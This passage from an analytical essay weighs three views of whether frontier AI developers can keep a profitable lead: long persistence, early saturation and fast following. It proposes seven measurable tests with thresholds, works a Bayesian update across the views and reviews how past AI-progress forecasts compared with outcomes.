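Customers may also stay with a company after rivals have caught up, because switching is expensive. The company would then have high prices and a profit that rises as research spending falls, as the long-persistence view predicts. Intel prospered in this way while its manufacturing was behind. New customers have nothing to switch from, so they wouldn't pay extra. Comparing what new and old customers pay would therefore show whether the profit comes from a lasting lead or from the expense of switching.

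Scaling can also continue while nobody earns a premium, either because several developers share the frontier or because customers don't need the extra ability. If $w$ is zero, a leader that is two years ahead loses the full $8 billion a year. Its training-loss curve and its lead over rivals would both support the long-persistence view, and only its customers' behaviour would show that demand had saturated.

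### Seven measures

This table gives the reading to expect on each measure if a view is right.

| Measure | Long persistence | Early saturation | Fast following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss against the forecast from smaller runs | On forecast | Worse than forecast, unless only demand fades | On forecast |
| Capability gained per tenfold rise in compute, methods fixed | Steady | Shrinking, unless only demand fades | Steady |
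| Months by which rivals trail | Many | Few, as models converge | Few, while models keep improving |
| Frontier premium | High for years | Falling towards zero | High at launch, gone once a rival matches the model |
| Share of spending on the newest model | High | Low and falling | High, but moving between developers |
| Extra usage for a higher score, at equal prices | Large | Close to none | Large, for whoever is ahead |
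| Margins | High even after research | Low even on serving | High on serving, near zero after research |

The thresholds below are judgement calls. Fixing them in advance matters more than their exact values, because people can easily find support for a favourite view in data they have already seen.

| Measure | Who holds the data | Main confounding factor | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against forecast | Developers | New tokenizer or mix of training text | At least 75% of the forecast drop over a tenfold step in effective compute; under 50% twice running is a break |
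| Capability per tenfold compute | Developers | Differences in post-training and thinking time | At least half the gain of the previous tenfold step |
| Rivals' delay | Independent testers; developers for unreleased models | Unreleased models | Median over two years: under 9 months is short, over 18 is long |
| Frontier premium | Public for list prices; buyers and sellers for discounts | Discounts and running costs | A year after launch, over 25% is lasting, under 10% is gone |
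| Spending on the newest model | Developers and cloud companies | Capacity limits | Over 50% is high, under 20% is low |
| Usage response | OpenRouter and large buyers | Price differences | For a 10-point lead, over 40% more usage is large, under 10% is negligible |
| Margins | Companies' accounts | Chip shortages and switching costs | Over 20% after research for four quarters is high; under 30% on serving is low |

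The loss test needs a tenfold step in compute because forecast errors could obscure the improvement from a smaller one. In Bryant and Liu's tests, the Chinchilla formula typically missed by 2% or more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, a 2% error is 0.015, which is most of its improvement on GPT-6 Astra. If the floor is 0.5 and the exponent matches the corrected Chinchilla fit, a tenfold step should lower the loss by about 0.09, and the same error would be about a sixth of that drop.

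Kaplan notes that developers rarely share such data. A company that doesn't want to reveal its plans could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast before training and the forecast itself afterwards. Outsiders could then check that the forecast hadn't changed.

Measuring what compute adds with methods held fixed takes a separate training run that combines a company's newest methods with the previous year's compute. The resulting model differs from the company's latest model only in compute, provided that both get the same later training. Davidson wants companies to report the results of such runs so that outsiders can measure progress in methods more accurately.

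They also need the same limit on thinking. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on why the loss of OpenAI's models began falling faster in 2026 while two broad capability indices showed no matching change in trend. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs, and that this skill can raise test scores while loss barely changes. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that reasoning before answering doesn't lower a model's loss. If a test allows unlimited thinking, researchers could therefore mistake gains from better reasoning for gains from compute.

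The choice of metric can also make progress appear to slow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If one step in compute multiplies the horizon by ten and the next by only five, the second may have added just as much ability.

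Growth in the time horizon is easier to measure than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people need for the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 hours or 62, so a threshold such as "40 hours by June" would be a poor test.

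The time rivals take to catch up has to be measured over about two years, because companies speed up at different times. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each sped up once, and whichever company was faster at the time set the pace of the frontier. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same reinforcement learning boost that OpenAI had received earlier. If so, Anthropic took a year or more to get the full benefit of an advance that was publicly known to exist, which is slower than proponents of the fast-following view usually assume. But Anthropic then overtook OpenAI, which doesn't fit the view that leads last either.

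The frontier premium has to be measured over a long window for a different reason. About half of the change in Zhu's price index came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini went on sale. Someone who looked only at the months between such releases could mistake slower price changes for lasting pricing power. Zhu also had only list prices, so if discounts grew over the period, buyers' actual costs fell faster than the index shows.

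Profit margins are the single measure that comes closest to telling all three views apart. Anthropic's current figures are consistent both with rivals following quickly and with the company investing in a long lead. Telling these two explanations apart would require research spending to level off without rivals catching up.

### Evidence that fits every view

Evidence can favour one view only if it is more likely under that view than under the others. Much of the evidence in public debate fails this test.

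For example, Tabarrok (2026) and Martindale (2026) draw opposite lessons from the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of ability. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than it appears, since the leaders' models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level. In *The price of AI is crashing*, Martindale argues that loyalty to one vendor has limited appeal when prices fall so fast. Both can be right about the cause they emphasise, because better technology lowers the cost of old abilities whether the leader is two years or two weeks ahead, and competition then passes the saving on to customers.

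Even the price of an answer may be less relevant than it looks. A reader of Roodman and Bye's essay expects it to fall much faster than the price of finished work, which also includes retries, checking and a person to approve the result.

Benchmarks that models have nearly solved are also poor evidence, because scores have to level off near 100%. On the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index, going from 94% to 97% takes about as much extra ability as going from 2% to 4%. So a three-point gain after years of large ones doesn't show that progress has stalled, and scores of 97% and 98% don't show that two developers have converged. Establishing either would require a harder test.

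A single disappointing release is weak evidence about scaling. If every release has a 20% chance of disappointing for ordinary reasons, such as a bad price or a botched training run, the chance of at least one disappointment in ten releases is 89%. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. Anyone who judged that level of pretraining by GPT-4.5's poor commercial reception would have dismissed it a year too early.

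Large investment plans show only what companies expect, and only roughly. A company that expects a long lead will spend heavily to get it, but so will one that expects rivals to catch up within months, because it can charge a premium only while it keeps spending. Under the early-saturation view, the plans are a mistake that hasn't become apparent yet, like those of memory-chip makers before prices collapsed in 1995 and 1996. The plans become informative when companies cut them or pay for them out of profit.

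### A worked update

Suppose that over the next year the leading developers' losses match their forecasts, while the frontier premium halves. If someone starts by giving each view a probability of one third, how much should this evidence change those probabilities?

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that view were true, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%:

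$$P(V_i \mid E) = \frac{P(V_i)\,P(E \mid V_i)}{\sum_j P(V_j)\,P(E \mid V_j)}$$

Here $V_i$ is one of the views and $E$ is the evidence. The likelihoods in the table are rough judgements. The loss result has a 40% likelihood under the early-saturation view because demand can fade while loss keeps falling. The halved premium has a 15% likelihood under the long-persistence view because a rival's good year could cause it. Under the fast-following view, the premium rises and falls with each release, so a halving is common but not certain.

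| | Long persistence | Early saturation | Fast following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that loss matches forecast | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that the premium then halves | 15% | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of both | 13.5% | 24% | 36% |
| Updated probability | 18% | 33% | 49% |

Based on the loss result alone, long persistence and fast following would each have a 41% probability, but the falling premium separates them. The probability of early saturation ends up unchanged, because the good loss result lowers it and the falling premium raises it by the same amount.

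Starting beliefs still matter a great deal. An investor who began with 60% on long persistence and 20% on each of the other two views would end at 40% on long persistence and 36% on fast following. This investor should be less willing to pay for a long lead than before, but can still reasonably consider long persistence the most likely outcome.

The data could also be wrong. Removing Zhu's suspect benchmarks can roughly halve the estimated premium but barely changes the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998), so a scale that ranks models well can still give the wrong premium. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the measured premium is unreliable, and that an unreliable measure would show a halving half the time whichever view is true. If each view again starts at one third, seeing a halving then leaves long persistence at 27% instead of 18%, and fast following at 46%.

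The evidence so far only weakly separates early saturation from fast following. Testing whether customers still switch to a better model at the same price would separate them more clearly. OpenRouter could run this test by offering users two models at equal prices. Suppose strong switching has a probability of 80% under long persistence and fast following, but only 20% under early saturation. Observing it would then change the table's final figures to 24% for long persistence, 11% for early saturation and 65% for fast following.

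### How past forecasts did

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress.

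| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
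| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were well above average, so most people missed by more. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

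He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to a later rise from 10% to 12%, when it is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasts of AI progress were roughly accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found the median close to the actual result on several tests. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath and 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and the results were 40.7% and 72.6%. The large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where models beat the forecast by 20 points. Forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds they were right.

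At the optimistic end, the scenario *AI 2027* described very fast progress towards superhuman AI. Two of its creators found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to 75% in July 2026. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

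The results in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) look much worse for the optimists. Only one of its five settled predictions came true, and the misses include predictions by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. But five predictions chosen for being high-profile are a small and unfair sample. The ledger also counts late predictions as misses, whereas Todd finds that company leaders did fairly well if what they promised in six months is allowed to take six to 18.

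This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent technical slowdown, but it shouldn't count as dozens of separate failures. Most of the misses happened because the faster trend after 2024 continued. A forecaster who predicted this would have done well on nearly all the tests. But a forecaster who now simply predicts faster progress every time could miss the next change of trend.

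The record also provides almost no evidence about who will profit. None of the forecasts above concerned how far rivals would trail, how large the frontier premium would be, or how much would remain after research costs. High revenue is consistent with both a lasting lead and a series of short ones. People who expect scaling laws to hold for a long time have earned some trust about the technology, but so have people who expect rivals to catch up quickly. The record therefore can't justify a high price for the leading company.

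OpenAI forecasts further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but for now almost any impressive result could count as confirming the forecast. It would be a better test if OpenAI named the abilities, and the tests for them, before its models reached that range. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist also thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.
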